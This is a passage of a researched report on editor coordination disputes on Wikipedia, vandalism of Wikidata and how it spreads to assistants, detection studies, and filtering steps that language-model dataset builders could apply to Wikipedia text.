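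Comparing how often editors are in contact is the right approach, but the result depends on the comparison group. People who have argued about the same few hundred articles for ten years will meet on talk pages constantly, whether or not they coordinate. A fair control would be equally active editors from the other side of the same dispute. If they were in contact just as often, the figures would show only that the subject attracts people who care about it.

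Klein, whose work the ADL's report cited, said the report misrepresented her findings and lacked the rigour of an academic study. Her co-author Grabowski disagreed. Jewish Voice for Peace, an anti-Zionist group, called the report an attempt to silence criticism of Israel and to retaliate against Wikipedia. In June 2024 English Wikipedia's editors had declared the ADL a generally unreliable source on the conflict, which the ADL considered part of a campaign to delegitimise it. Jewish Insider reported that the Tech for Palestine group was partly responsible for that decision. The ADL's grievance over the decision is a reason to want the report's underlying data, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

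In 2026 the ADL followed up by complaining that the unreviewed work of banned editors still biases Wikipedia. But the committee barred them for their behavior, so the bans aren't evidence that their edits were false. Someone could check this by taking a random sample of edits by barred editors from both camps, hiding the names, and asking specialists to compare each edit with its source. A matching sample from editors who were never in trouble would show how much error is normal.

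Twenty-three members of the House of Representatives cited the first report in a letter asking the Foundation for data on disputes, reverts and administrators' actions. In August 2025 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, also citing the ADL, opened an inquiry into alleged bias. They described it as part of an investigation into efforts by foreign operations, and by people at publicly subsidised universities, to influence American opinion.

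An inquiry of this kind could obtain evidence that outsiders lack, such as private messages or account data. It could also frighten volunteers who have done nothing wrong and simply hold an unpopular view. Volunteers already had reason to fear exposure, because The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, had reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and expose editors whose work it considered antisemitic. Editors who expect to be exposed may stop working on the subject and leave it to people who have less to lose or who hide their identities more carefully.

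### Larry Sanger's appeal to his followers

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales, has long accused it of left-wing bias. In 2026 he drafted a plan for a WikiProject, a team of volunteers with a shared interest, to promote "intellectual diversity". While editors were deciding whether to accept it, he asked his 91,000 followers on X to influence the discussion. Editors then banned him indefinitely for canvassing, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*.

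Sanger regards the ban as proof of his complaint. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he writes that a "small clique of ideologically motivated bullies" has captured the site and bans those who don't fall in line. He also wants administrators to give their real names. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026) quotes a comment by Dariusz Jemielniak, who studies Wikipedia, that raises the same point.

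His opponents say that his views had nothing to do with the ban. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* argues that the draft project was permissible and that only the recruiting broke the rules. The distinction is fair, because if even 1% of his followers had joined in, more than 900 people chosen for their loyalty to one side would have swamped a discussion that normally attracts a few dozen. The committee also punished canvassing in the case of Tech for Palestine's members, so the rule does not look like an excuse.

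Sanger has a better case on procedure. Discussions about a ban are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours, but someone imposed his sooner, according to the extract from 404 Media on Slashdot. The outcome would probably have been the same, because editors already broadly agreed that he had violated the rules. Still, one difference between the Serbian and Croatian editions was that Serbian administrators had to follow written procedures, and a minimum discussion period protects people only if it also applies to those most editors dislike.

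Capturing an edition the way Croatian Wikipedia was captured would take more than an unfair majority. There, a few people chose the administrators and CheckUsers, and nobody inside the edition could remove them. English Wikipedia has procedures for removing administrators, and its elected committee has punished people on several sides. Sanger may be right that its editors lean one way, but that would be a problem of who volunteers, which banning a clique would not solve.

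### Telling coordination from shared opinion

Agreement between editors is poor evidence of a conspiracy. Two editors who both think an article is biased may vote the same way in 19 discussions out of 20 without exchanging a message.

Turnout can reveal more. Suppose that five editors each take part in one in five of the discussions on a subject. If they choose independently, the chance that all five join any given discussion is

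0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If they all appeared together in 10 out of 200 discussions, something must have brought them there. It could be a private message, but it could also be a news story, or one of the public lists of open discussions that Wikipedia keeps by subject.

Comparing a group's turnout with that of its regular opponents can help show whether the group coordinated privately. A news story or a public list reaches both camps, so both should turn up in greater numbers, while a private message reaches only one. Five allies who arrive within an hour at an obscure discussion that their opponents miss are therefore more suspicious than 50 people from both sides at a famous one.

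Inconsistency is another sign. An editor who rejects a website as unreliable, then defends it when an ally cites it, is probably supporting the ally. In the Polish case, the Arbitration Committee noted that some parties had defended others. Friends also defend each other, so this is weak evidence unless it happens often and contradicts the editors' own stated views.

Leaked messages are the best evidence of coordination because they can show one person asking and another complying. The CAMERA emails, the Discord group and Sanger's posts all contained requests for help. But a request that nobody acted on shows only an attempt, so an investigator has to match the messages to edits. A leak can also serve as an experiment if publicity closes a chat group, because the members lose their meeting place while their opinions stay the same. If they then stop turning up on the same pages, the chat had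 probably brought them together. If they continue, they may have been acting independently all along, or they may have found another channel.

Coordination among editors doesn't determine whether an article is accurate. Volunteers often coordinate openly to improve articles on medicine or military history, and strangers who share a blind spot can produce a slanted page without any plan. Jasenovac was an extermination camp, so removing those words made the text less accurate whether or not the editors who did it had met on Discord. A language model trained on a slanted page would learn the same slant whether or not its editors had coordinated.

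## Vandalism and manipulation of Wikidata

Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's database of facts, has one entry per subject for all languages, so a single false value can appear in articles in many languages and in a voice assistant's answers. The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, could change only what readers of that edition saw. Researchers have built software to catch bad edits to Wikidata. It works well on insults but much less well on plausible false facts from registered accounts.

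### Inside an entry

Wikidata opened in October 2012, and almost anyone can edit it. Each of its main entries, called items, describes one thing, such as a person, a country or a song. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) uses Barack Obama's item, Q76, as an example.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Barack Obama |
| Description | 44th President of the United States |
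| Alias | Barack Hussein Obama II |
| Statement | instance of: human |
| Statement | date of birth: 4 August 1961 |
| Sitelinks | Links to the Wikipedia articles about Obama in each language |

Wikidata's statements are the same in every language, unlike its labels, descriptions and aliases, which can differ. This is because a statement pairs a property with a value, and the software stores the property, and often the value, as an identifier, such as P569 for "date of birth" or Q5 for "human". Vietnamese readers see Q5 as "người".

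Editors can attach references to a statement to show where its value came from, and qualifiers to narrow it, such as the year of a population figure. If a property has several values, they can mark the best one as preferred or a wrong one as deprecated.

### How one value spreads

Suppose the Wikidata item for the fire at Corbel Dyeworks gives the number of deaths as 14, and the employee changes it to 4. Many infoboxes, the summary boxes beside Wikipedia articles, take their figures from Wikidata, so the French and Bosnian articles on the fire might both show four deaths even though nobody has edited either article.

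Wikidata's developers intended values to spread this way. Lydia Pintscher, who manages the project at Wikimedia Germany, explained in *Wikipedia's not so little sister is finding its own way* (2020) that small Wikipedia editions couldn't keep up with changing facts, such as the death of a famous person. With Wikidata, one volunteer can update them all. Pintscher wrote that more than half of all articles in Wikimedia projects used Wikidata, but this overstates Wikipedia's exposure, because in 2020 Wikidata affected the content of only about 5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

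Some editions let infoboxes show only statements that have references, according to a reader's comment below the essay. Another reader objected that a reference shows only that someone has given a source, and the source may not meet Wikipedia's standards. Requiring references would not stop the Corbel edit, because the old newspaper reference can stay attached to the new number. Volunteers who watch the article may also miss the change, since they see edits to the Wikidata item only if they have turned that option on.

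Search engines and voice assistants use Wikidata too. Its contents are in the public domain, so a company can copy a value without crediting the source. Google does not document how it builds the fact panels in its search results, which makes a false value there hard to trace.

### Siri's wrong answers

In October 2017, Apple's assistant Siri told people that Bulgaria's national anthem was the pop song "Despacito" (Segarra, *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*, 2017). IBTimes UK's *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* reported that the cause was unclear at the time and that Siri usually took its information from Wikipedia. The false answer came from Bulgaria's Wikidata item, which had been vandalised, and *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) identifies the revision responsible.

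Siri also relied on Wikidata when it reported that the comic book writer Stan Lee had died on July 2, 2018. A user had added a false date of death to his Wikidata item, according to Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018). The error seems to have lasted less than a day.

Other wrong answers from Siri came from Wikipedia. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* reported that when vandals repeatedly replaced Donald Trump's picture in his article with an image of a penis, Siri showed that image too. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* found that a racist answer to "What is an Indian?" came from an edit made on June 8, 2017. Siri was apparently using a cached copy of the article.

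### Why a bare value is hard to judge

These errors were easy to notice because listeners knew the right answer or could quickly check it. But if someone changed the death toll at a dye factory from 14 to 4, few people would question it. In an article, a careful reader might notice that another sentence mentions fourteen coffins or names the dead, but someone reviewing the Wikidata edit sees only the change in the number.

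Wikidata's software almost always writes the edit summary, so the employee could not disguise the change as "fixed typo". But the summary also gives investigators little help, because it lacks the odd phrases and misspellings that can link sockpuppet accounts.

Wikidata's editors write rules, called constraints, that flag suspicious values, such as a second capital for a country. The software doesn't enforce these rules, because real cases often break them. Enforcing them would not block an edit that gave a death toll of four, because that value breaks no rule.

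Even experts are often unsure how to judge an edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, and discarded about a quarter of them because the editor could not decide. The sample probably contained more doubtful edits than usual, because the researchers chose edits from across the range of risk scores.

### Counting vandalism

Heindorf and colleagues built the first large collection of Wikidata vandalism from the database's full history up to November 2014. They excluded bot edits, which made up 85% of all revisions, and kept 24 million edits by people.

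The researchers labelled vandalism automatically by looking at the use of rollback, a tool that reverts all of the latest editor's consecutive changes to an item with one click. Only about 200 administrators and other trusted users could use it, and the rules reserved it for vandalism and test edits. The researchers labelled as vandalism all 103,205 edits that these users had rolled back, or about one in every 230 edits.

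They then checked samples by hand and found vandalism in 86% of 1,000 edits that volunteers had rolled back, and in 11 of 1,000 edits that nobody had reverted. A rate of about 1% across 24 million edits would mean about 240,000 cases of unlabelled vandalism, more than twice the number of edits labelled as vandalism. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and editors may have corrected some of these errors by hand, but more vandalism probably went unlabelled than was labelled.

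About 57% of the recorded vandalism was in labels, descriptions and aliases, and about 40% was in statements and sitelinks. Items about famous people attracted the most vandalism, but the most vandalised, about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, had only 47 cases. In 70% of cases, the item had no other recorded vandalism, so protecting the most popular items would prevent little of it.

People without accounts made 86% of the labelled edits, but only 12% of all the edits they made were vandalism.

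### The WSDM Cup

The WSDM Cup 2017, a public contest named after a conference on web search and data mining, used a larger version of the collection. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) reports that this version contained about 82 million edits by people, of which 198,147, or one in 417, were labeled as vandalism.

The contestants' software had to score edits in the order people made them. The server let it see at most 16 edits ahead, so it could not use later reverts as clues. Five teams completed the task. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) describes the winner, Buffaloberry, a program designed to narrow down suspicious edits for people to check. Buffaloberry scored a random act of vandalism higher than a random good edit 94.7% of the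 time.

Accuracy, the share of edits that a program classifies correctly, is an even poorer guide here than on Wikipedia, because vandalism is so much rarer. Among 100,000 edits with the collection's rate of vandalism, about 240 would be bad. A program that is right about 99% of the bad edits and 99% of the good ones would catch 238 of the 240 but also flag 998 good edits. If p is the share of edits that are vandalism, r the share of vandalism that the program catches and f the share of good edits that it flags, the share of its warnings that are correct is

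rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

which comes to about 19%. The program would be 99% accurate, yet four out of five of its warnings would be false.

The contest's test data had even less vandalism, with 11,043 cases in about 10.4 million edits. The table shows how the winner and the third-placed program, Loganberry, would have performed if they had flagged every edit scoring above 0.5. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and catch rates.

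| Program | Accuracy | Vandalism caught | Vandalism missed | Good edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.89% | 0 | 11,043 | 0 |
| Buffaloberry | 99.91% | 2,900 | 8,100 | 1,400 |
| Loganberry | 92.85% | 8,500 | 2,600 | 744,000 |

The organisers ranked the programs by how well they ordered edits, so the teams had little reason to adjust their scores to suit this threshold. Loganberry could have flagged far fewer good edits with a higher threshold, but it would have missed more vandalism.

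All the programs detected vandalism better in labels and descriptions than in statements. Vandals often put swear words or odd capital letters in a label, whereas a false statement can look normal. The programs also did worse on registered users, whose vandalism seemed more sophisticated in spot checks. For these users, Buffaloberry ranked a bad edit above a good one 82% of the time, compared with 94% for people without accounts. Both weaknesses apply when an employee with an account changes a number in a statement.

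On June 19, 2016, a single trusted user made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits with an editing tool. These were about 12% of the edits labelled as vandalism in the two-month test. Without them, Buffaloberry's overall score would have been 98.8% instead of 94.7%. Nothing suggests that the user meant harm, but someone who took over a trusted account could exploit the same weakness.

### Bias against newcomers

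Much of the programs' success came from information about the editor. The Foundation's classifier for Wikidata, part of its ORES system, relied heavily on the editor's characteristics. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) reports that the classifier could catch 89% of vandalism while reducing patrollers' workload by 98%. Patrollers would still have to review the remaining 2%, or about 3,400 edits a day at the contest's volume.

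In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) compared the average vandalism scores that detectors gave to good edits by people with and without accounts. Their earlier detector, WDVD, scored good edits by people without accounts 311 times as high, on average, as good edits by registered users. For ORES, the ratio was 133.

In one example, two people separately recorded that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne. WDVD gave the edit by the person without an account a score of 0.0908 and the edit by the registered user a score of 0.0001.

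The difference the detectors had learned was real. In the data, 0.03% of edits by registered users were vandalism, compared with 9% of edits by people without accounts. But the other 91% of edits by people without accounts were not vandalism, and these were more likely to be reverted because of vandalism by others without accounts.

Volunteers showed the same bias against people without accounts. A reviewer who could not see who had made the edits judged 1,103 of them to be harmless. Volunteers had wrongly rolled back 145 of these, including 103 by people without accounts. If having an account had made no difference, about 17 of the 145 would have been by people without accounts. Software trained on volunteers' decisions learns this bias. When the researchers corrected a sample of labels by hand, WDVD's ratio fell from 311 to about 143.

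They then built a detector, FAIR-S, that ignores the editor and considers only the item, the property, the value and the type of edit. It reduced the ratio to 11.9, but a smaller share of the edits it flagged were vandalism. Averaged across possible thresholds, that share was 0.316, compared with 0.547 for WDVD.

A simpler method did slightly better. The researchers kept WDVD but replaced each score c for a person without an account with

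c* = c^3.22,

which turns 0.5 into about 0.11 and 0.9 into about 0.71. After they had rescaled the results to represent probabilities, the ratio was 11.8 and the precision measure was 0.340. The drawback is that it is harder to explain to an editor why the software flagged an edit.

Another version, FAIR-E, checked whether an item, a property and a value fitted together. It learned, for example, that someone with a citizenship is rarely an "instance of" an animal. This helps against pranks, but a false occupation can fit as well as the true one. The study covered only links between items, not numbers or dates, so it did not test edits like the one to Corbel's death toll.

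### Turning edits into text

In 2025 Trokhymovych and colleagues used a language model to try to judge the content of edits better. Their system, Graph2Text, replaces Wikidata's identification numbers with English labels, so the model can receive the words "Bulgaria", "anthem" and "Despacito" instead of three codes. It also adds a word to show whether the editor inserted, changed or removed something. A small model trained on about 100 languages scores each change, and a second program combines the scores with information about the edit and the editor.

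The researchers tested the system on 645,264 edits from the summer of 2023. In 92.4% of comparisons between a reverted edit and one that stood, it gave the reverted edit a higher score. To find 99% of the reverted edits, patrollers would have needed to check 29% of the edits, compared with 55% using ORES. The system also did better than ORES on the edits the experienced editor had judged. These results don't show how common vandalism is, because the researchers had kept all the reverted edits but only a sample of the others.

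Graph2Text was also somewhat fairer, flagging edits by people without accounts 4.4 times as often as edits by registered users, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. A version that used only the content lowered the ratio to 2.1 but was less accurate, and the researchers chose the more accurate version, as they had for Wikipedia's multilingual model. These ratios include all flagged edits, good and bad, so they are not comparable with the ratio of 311 for WDVD.

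Non-English text remains more vulnerable to vandalism than English text. Volunteers reverted edits to it more than twice as often, and vandalism in it lasted more than twice as long. The new system outperformed ORES on both English and non-English text, but the improvement was larger for English.

The system also does not read changes to qualifiers or ranks. Someone could add "number of deaths: 4" to the item on Corbel's fire and then mark the true value, 14, as deprecated. The system would read the addition but not the change of rank, which could make infoboxes stop showing 14. Volunteers also reverted additions less often than any other type of edit.

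The system was not yet in use when the researchers described it. They said it still needed testing with editors and a community discussion.

### Promotion and disputed borders

These studies measured vandalism, so they provide little evidence about promotion. Volunteers are supposed to use rollback for vandalism and test edits, and a publicist's careful additions are neither. Corbel's publicist could add three awards and a charity to the company's item, all true and referenced. If nobody had linked the item to the fire, a program that wrote company profiles from Wikidata would mention the awards but not the deaths.

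Wikidata can also help expose promotion. An item's sitelinks list the articles about its subject in every language, which makes a campaign like the one for David Woodard easy to see.

Political disputes need different treatment because two editors can honestly disagree about a border or a person's nationality. Pintscher explains that Wikidata records different views with their sources rather than trying to establish one truth. An item on a disputed territory can therefore list two countries and show which official bodies support each claim. An editor who replaces one sourced claim with another removes information, even if the new claim is also true.

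This works less well for infoboxes and assistants that can show only one answer, so editors may argue about which country to mark as preferred. The dispute over Estonians' birthplaces could also become an argument of this kind.

Software that detects vandalism handles such disputes poorly. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edit wars from their data because about half of the reverted edits in them were good. In a hand-checked sample, FAIR-S flagged 73 good edits by people without accounts as vandalism, and six of these concerned a person's citizenship.

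### Training data and other knowledge bases

There is little public evidence about how much language models learn from Wikidata. Neither GPT-3's data mixture nor Olmo 3's main mixture lists it as a source. The clearest documented use is in NVIDIA's web-search exercises.

Wikidata's contents can also reach a model through Wikipedia, but rarely through snapshots of its wikitext. When an infobox takes a number from Wikidata, the article's wikitext contains only an instruction to fetch it. A web crawl can save the displayed page, including the number, so it could collect conflicting values, such as "4" from the infobox and "fourteen" from the article text.

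A developer could also turn statements into sentences automatically, much as Graph2Text does to check edits. If a program wrote one sentence about Corbel's fire in each of 50 languages, a single false value would produce 50 false sentences that looked like independent evidence but all came from one edit.

Chatbots can also query Wikidata directly. In October 2025, Wikimedia Germany and two technology companies released a search tool that lets AI systems do so in ordinary language.

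There is even less research on other open knowledge bases. In 2015 Heindorf and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers on detecting bad edits to structured databases, one on the map project OpenStreetMap and one on Freebase, a general database that Google owned. The Freebase researchers counted an addition as low quality if someone deleted it within four weeks, which would miss false values that lasted longer. Google later closed Freebase in favour of Wikidata.

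Two other well-known databases, DBpedia and Yago, extract facts from Wikipedia, so a false value in an article can enter them without anyone editing the databases. If a developer checked Corbel's death toll by comparing DBpedia with Wikipedia, the two might agree only because DBpedia had copied Wikipedia.

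## What dataset builders can do before training

Dataset builders choose which version of Wikipedia's volunteer-edited text a model learns from. They could use public records to skip recent edits, leave out text that few people have reviewed, or check one language edition against another. The documentation for open corpora from 2025 and 2026 describes almost none of these steps. The builders mostly fix the formatting and keep whatever text was in the Wikipedia snapshot.

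### What open corpora do now

For *Olmo 3*, the researchers used the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. They removed the markup and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer to exclude templates and pages that their software had failed to read. Kandpal and colleagues also added about 330,000 wikis that the Wikimedia Foundation does not run. They removed pages from wikis that seemed to hold a lot of copyrighted material under false licences, which is a check on legality rather than accuracy.

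*FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025) is a copy of Wikipedia in 325 languages, and NVIDIA drew its quiz questions from it. Its filters remove redirects, very short pages, pages in the wrong alphabet, and pages in non-English editions that are mostly in English. Penedo downloaded the pages through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose files include reliability signals, but the dataset's published list of fields doesn't include those signals.

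*SYNTH* (2025) describes a dataset of exercises that language models wrote from about 50,000 articles that volunteers had listed as the most important. The builders wanted to be able to trace every factual statement to an encyclopedia article. This guards against facts the models make up, but it would not catch a false statement in the article. The choice of articles probably protects the dataset more, since many editors tend to watch articles on important subjects. But that choice also leaves out more than 99% of English Wikipedia, including any article like Corbel's.

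| Corpus | Wikipedia text | Main filters | Record of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | English and Simple English | Markup, very short pages | Month of the snapshot |
| Common Pile | English, with talk pages | Markup | Month of the snapshot |
| *FineWiki* | 325 languages | Format, length, language | Revision number and date for each page |
| *SYNTH* | About 50,000 core articles, plus some specialised subjects | Poor reasoning in the generated text | Source text for the exercises |

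Developers tend to give all of Wikipedia a single quality rating, so an edit made an hour before the snapshot gets the same rating as a paragraph that has stood for ten years. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), like NVIDIA's earlier reports, counts Wikipedia as a high-quality source.

### Choosing a version that has lasted

A builder could take the latest revision of each page that stayed live for at least two days, instead of the newest one. An insult that lasted five minutes could never enter the corpus, however well the vandal had timed it. The builder wouldn't have to wait for the Foundation to adopt a random copying order or a holding period. By the 2026 figures for tagged edits, volunteers make 78% of their reverts on Wikipedias within 48 hours, so the rule would exclude about that share of the edits they eventually undo.

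But the rule also delays corrections. Suppose a volunteer restores "fourteen" to the Corbel article on May 31, after "four" has stood for three years. On June 1, the latest version that has lasted two days is still the false one.

A builder who can wait a month can use later reverts to filter a snapshot, which is a better option. For a snapshot taken on June 1, the builder can check the page histories in July, leave out the edits that volunteers reverted during June, and keep the rest, including corrections. This makes the corpus a month older, which matters little for pretraining, and requires the full edit histories, which run to several terabytes.

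The two-day rule is hard to apply to busy pages. If people edit an election article every hour, no version lasts two days, and the builder might get text from before the vote. The builder could apply the rule to sentences instead of whole pages, but would then have to track each sentence through the page's edit history.

Builders could rely on human review instead of a waiting period. On German Wikipedia, they could take the latest approved version of each article, though reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism. English Wikipedia marks unreviewed articles less than 90 days old with a request that search engines not list them. Wikimedia Enterprise includes this marker in its feed, according to its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. Dropping the marked pages would exclude many new advertisements like those Orangemoody sold, but the marker disappears after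 90 days even if nobody has reviewed the page.

None of these rules requires the builder to decide who is right in a dispute, because the volunteers do that. Under a waiting period, text that no volunteer challenges counts as approved, so the false death toll at Corbel would pass.

### Scoring text by how much of it survives

Waiting periods measure a text's survival in days. It may be more informative to count how many later editors had a chance to change the text but left it alone. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) developed such a measure in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, and it became the basis of the WikiTrust system.

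Suppose Corbel's publicist adds 100 words about the company's charity work, and the next three editors leave 80, 64 and 51 of them in place. The text's score is the number α that satisfies

100 + 80 + 64 + 51 = 100(1 + α + α² + α³),

which is about 0.8, because each editor kept roughly 80% of what was there. An insult that the next editor deletes scores 0.

Some edits add little text, so WikiTrust also measures whether an edit moved the page towards its later form. If d is the amount of change between two versions, the score is

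(d(before, later) − d(after, later)) / d(before, after).

An inserted or deleted word counts as 1 and a replaced word as ½. When the employee changes "fourteen" to "four", d(before, after) is ½. If the next editor restores "fourteen", the later version matches the original, and the score is (0 − ½) / ½ = −1, the worst possible. If the next editor instead corrects a misspelled word in another section without noticing the number, the later version differs from the original by two replaced words and from the employee's version by one, so the score is (1 − ½) / ½ = +1, the best possible.

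So the employee gets full credit from someone who never checked the death toll. Biased text on a page that gets little attention also survives because no one checks it.

The software uses these scores to calculate a reputation for each author, and gives more weight to the judgement of authors with high reputations. Adler and de Alfaro tested whether an author's reputation predicted how well their next edits would last. On French Wikipedia, measured by the amount of change, other editors soon undid 5.7% of all edits by registered users and 23.9% of edits by users with low reputations. Seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from Italian Wikipedia. Among edits that had soon disappeared, they judged 66% to be bad if the author had a low reputation and 16% if not. Good edits can also disappear, for example when the news they report goes out of date.

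New accounts have to start with a reputation near zero, because otherwise a vandal could regain a good reputation by registering again. A dataset builder who dropped text by low-reputation authors would therefore lose honest newcomers' work along with the vandalism.

*Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to single words. A new word's starting trust value depends on its author's reputation. The value rises when other people revise the page, and rises more if they edit nearby. Editors can raise it only up to the level of their own reputation, and repeated revisions by the same recent editors don't count. In one example, someone changed the Danish prime minister's name from Fogh to Fjogh, a pun on the Danish word for fool, and the system highlighted the altered name.

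The researchers tested this on 1,000 articles with at least 200 revisions each. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up only 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted in the next version. A builder could therefore remove much of the unstable text while losing little text overall. But about two-thirds of the low-trust words remained in the next revision, so much of what the builder removed would be sound and recent. Deleting single words would also ruin sentences, so the builder would have to drop the whole sentence or go back to an earlier version of it.

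An article like Corbel's, with perhaps 30 revisions, would not have qualified for the test. The researchers also measured whether text lasted, not whether it was true, because truth is harder to define and takes much more work to check. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes this kind of trust as a measure of how much the crowd believes the text. On Croatian Wikipedia, most of the remaining editors belonged to the group in control, so its version of Jasenovac might have scored well. New sockpuppet accounts would struggle to raise each other's scores, but some hidden networks lasted for years, long enough to earn good reputations.

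Word-level scoring can help somewhat with deletions, since WikiTrust marks where text was cut and keeps a record of the deleted words. To recover the study missing from AGRA's article, a builder would have to search for long-lived passages that had disappeared and decide whether to put them back, because a filter that only removes suspicious text would not restore them.

The method also needs adapting for some languages. WikiTrust's developers built it for languages that put spaces between words. *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) describes how researchers had to split Japanese text into words before they could use the method.

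### Signals from Wikimedia Enterprise

A builder who doesn't want to process edit histories can get simpler indicators from Wikimedia Enterprise. Its files can include the estimated probability that volunteers will revert the latest revision, the number of edits its author has made, any protection on the page, and a flag for breaking news. The English files also include counts of tags such as "citation needed" and neutrality warnings, which the usual cleaning removes. The company offers free accounts with monthly snapshots and charges for heavier use. Its free English and French dataset includes the revert-risk scores and two scores for references.

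Revert risk is best at catching crude vandalism, and a dataset builder can reject edits at a lower score than volunteers can. A bot that wrongly reverts a newcomer may lose the encyclopedia a volunteer, but a builder who wrongly rejects a revision just gets the previous version of the article, which is usually almost the same. A setting that rejects 10% of good edits would be intolerable on the live site but might be acceptable for a training corpus. The builder would also have to score the previous version, in case the rejected edit was a newcomer's removal of vandalism.

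Wikimedia Enterprise published an example that shows how rough the scores are. The latest revision of the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics had an estimated 72% chance of being reverted, but the edit seemed harmless from its description. The editor, who had made 1,632 edits, described it as an attempt to simplify one cell of the summary box.

These signals also describe only the latest revision. If a trusted volunteer fixes a comma after the Corbel employee's edit, the file shows the volunteer's record and the low risk of the comma fix, while "four" remains in the text. The company warns that one revision cannot establish trust, even if the most trusted editor made it, and that some signals are missing in some languages.

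The counts of neutrality complaints are more useful against slanted articles, but only if someone has complained. Reference scores might help a builder find pages that cite sources such as the Pravda network. Coverage of Wikidata is newer. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* records that developers have added revert risk scores to Wikidata entries in the feed but made them optional, so an entry can arrive without one. The builder then has to either trust the unscored entry or discard it.

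Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the signals are not filters or judgments of accuracy. Dataset builders who use the company's numbers have to set their own thresholds and are responsible for what those thresholds exclude.

### Comparing language editions

A builder could also look for articles on the same subject that disagree between language editions. Wikidata already links these articles, and a language model could compare their statements. If the French article on Corbel still gives fourteen deaths, the comparison would flag the English article's "four". It would also have flagged the Croatian article on Jasenovac, because larger editions contradicted it.

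Agreement between Wikipedia's language editions is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Volunteers often translate articles, so five editions may repeat one mistake, and infoboxes in many languages can draw on the same false Wikidata value. David Woodard's promoters wrote about him in 335 languages, so a check for agreement would have found many matching articles. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar test for the wider web, accepting material only if it appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, but the test would also reject facts published on only one.

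The same loss of coverage would be serious on Wikipedia, since the articles that most need checking against another edition often exist in only one language. The majority of editions can also be wrong. A small edition may have the best account of a local event, and if most editions call an Estonian's birthplace "Estonia", that doesn't settle what a biography should call it. A builder could send such conflicts to specialists who read both languages, or keep both versions and let the model learn that people disagree.

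Dataset builders could avoid some of these problems by checking the cited sources. Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) built MegaWika 2, a multilingual collection that stores Wikipedia articles with the text of their web sources and the exact position of each citation. Software could use this collection to test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A citation to a 1987 newspaper could be checked this way only if someone had put the newspaper online.

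### Removing text by blocked accounts

When administrators expose a network of paid editors, a builder could remove everything its accounts wrote. This requires knowing who wrote each word, which takes more than comparing each revision with the one before it. If a vandal blanks a page and a volunteer restores it, that comparison attributes the whole article to the volunteer. Adler and colleagues avoided this by keeping a record of deleted text and attributing it to its first author when someone restores it.

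Removal works best against added advertising. It is less effective against a changed fact, because taking out the employee's "four" leaves a sentence with no number, and the builder must still find what was there before. It cannot restore a deleted passage. In AGRA's case, it would have removed the account's list of AGRA's own reports without restoring the critical study.

Removing all text added by blocked accounts would also remove much good text, because administrators block accounts for many reasons and some blocked accounts have edited thousands of pages. A builder could remove only text from accounts blocked for undisclosed paid editing or sockpuppetry, but that would still remove useful work such as Swmmng's articles on Czech art.

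The method also relies on the judgement of whoever controls the blocks. Removing text by people whom Croatian Wikipedia's nationalist administrators had blocked would have made the training data more slanted. A list of blocked accounts also omits those discovered after it was compiled, so a corpus from 2021 could not have excluded most of a network that volunteers fully uncovered in 2024.

### Keeping a record of what a model read

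Manipulation is often exposed years later, so dataset builders need a way to check old corpora for it. Recording the exact revision used for each page makes this possible, though it doesn't detect manipulation by itself. The record takes little storage and doesn't require excluding any pages.

*FineWiki* keeps such a record. Its entry on the 10th Tank Corps, a Soviet unit, has a revision number and shows that the text dates from July 2023, although Penedo used snapshots from August 2025. Anyone can open that revision in the public history and see which accounts had edited the page by then. *FineWiki* also stores the original wikitext, which helps if volunteers have since deleted the page, because ordinary users can then no longer see its history.

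A record of the corpus doesn't show which documents a particular model was trained on, because training may use only part of the corpus. *Olmo 3* provides a reconstruction of the data drawn during training, including every document that contributed at least one token. An investigator with a list of articles from an exposed network could search this reconstruction to find which ones the model was trained on. Copies from the web crawl would be harder to date because they have no Wikipedia revision number.

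Outsiders can't begin such a search for the most widely used chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed which Wikipedia snapshots their current models were trained on. They also haven't disclosed whether they select revisions, score text or remove the work of blocked accounts, though they may do all of this. When volunteers expose the next network, only the companies will be able to check whether its articles were in their training data.
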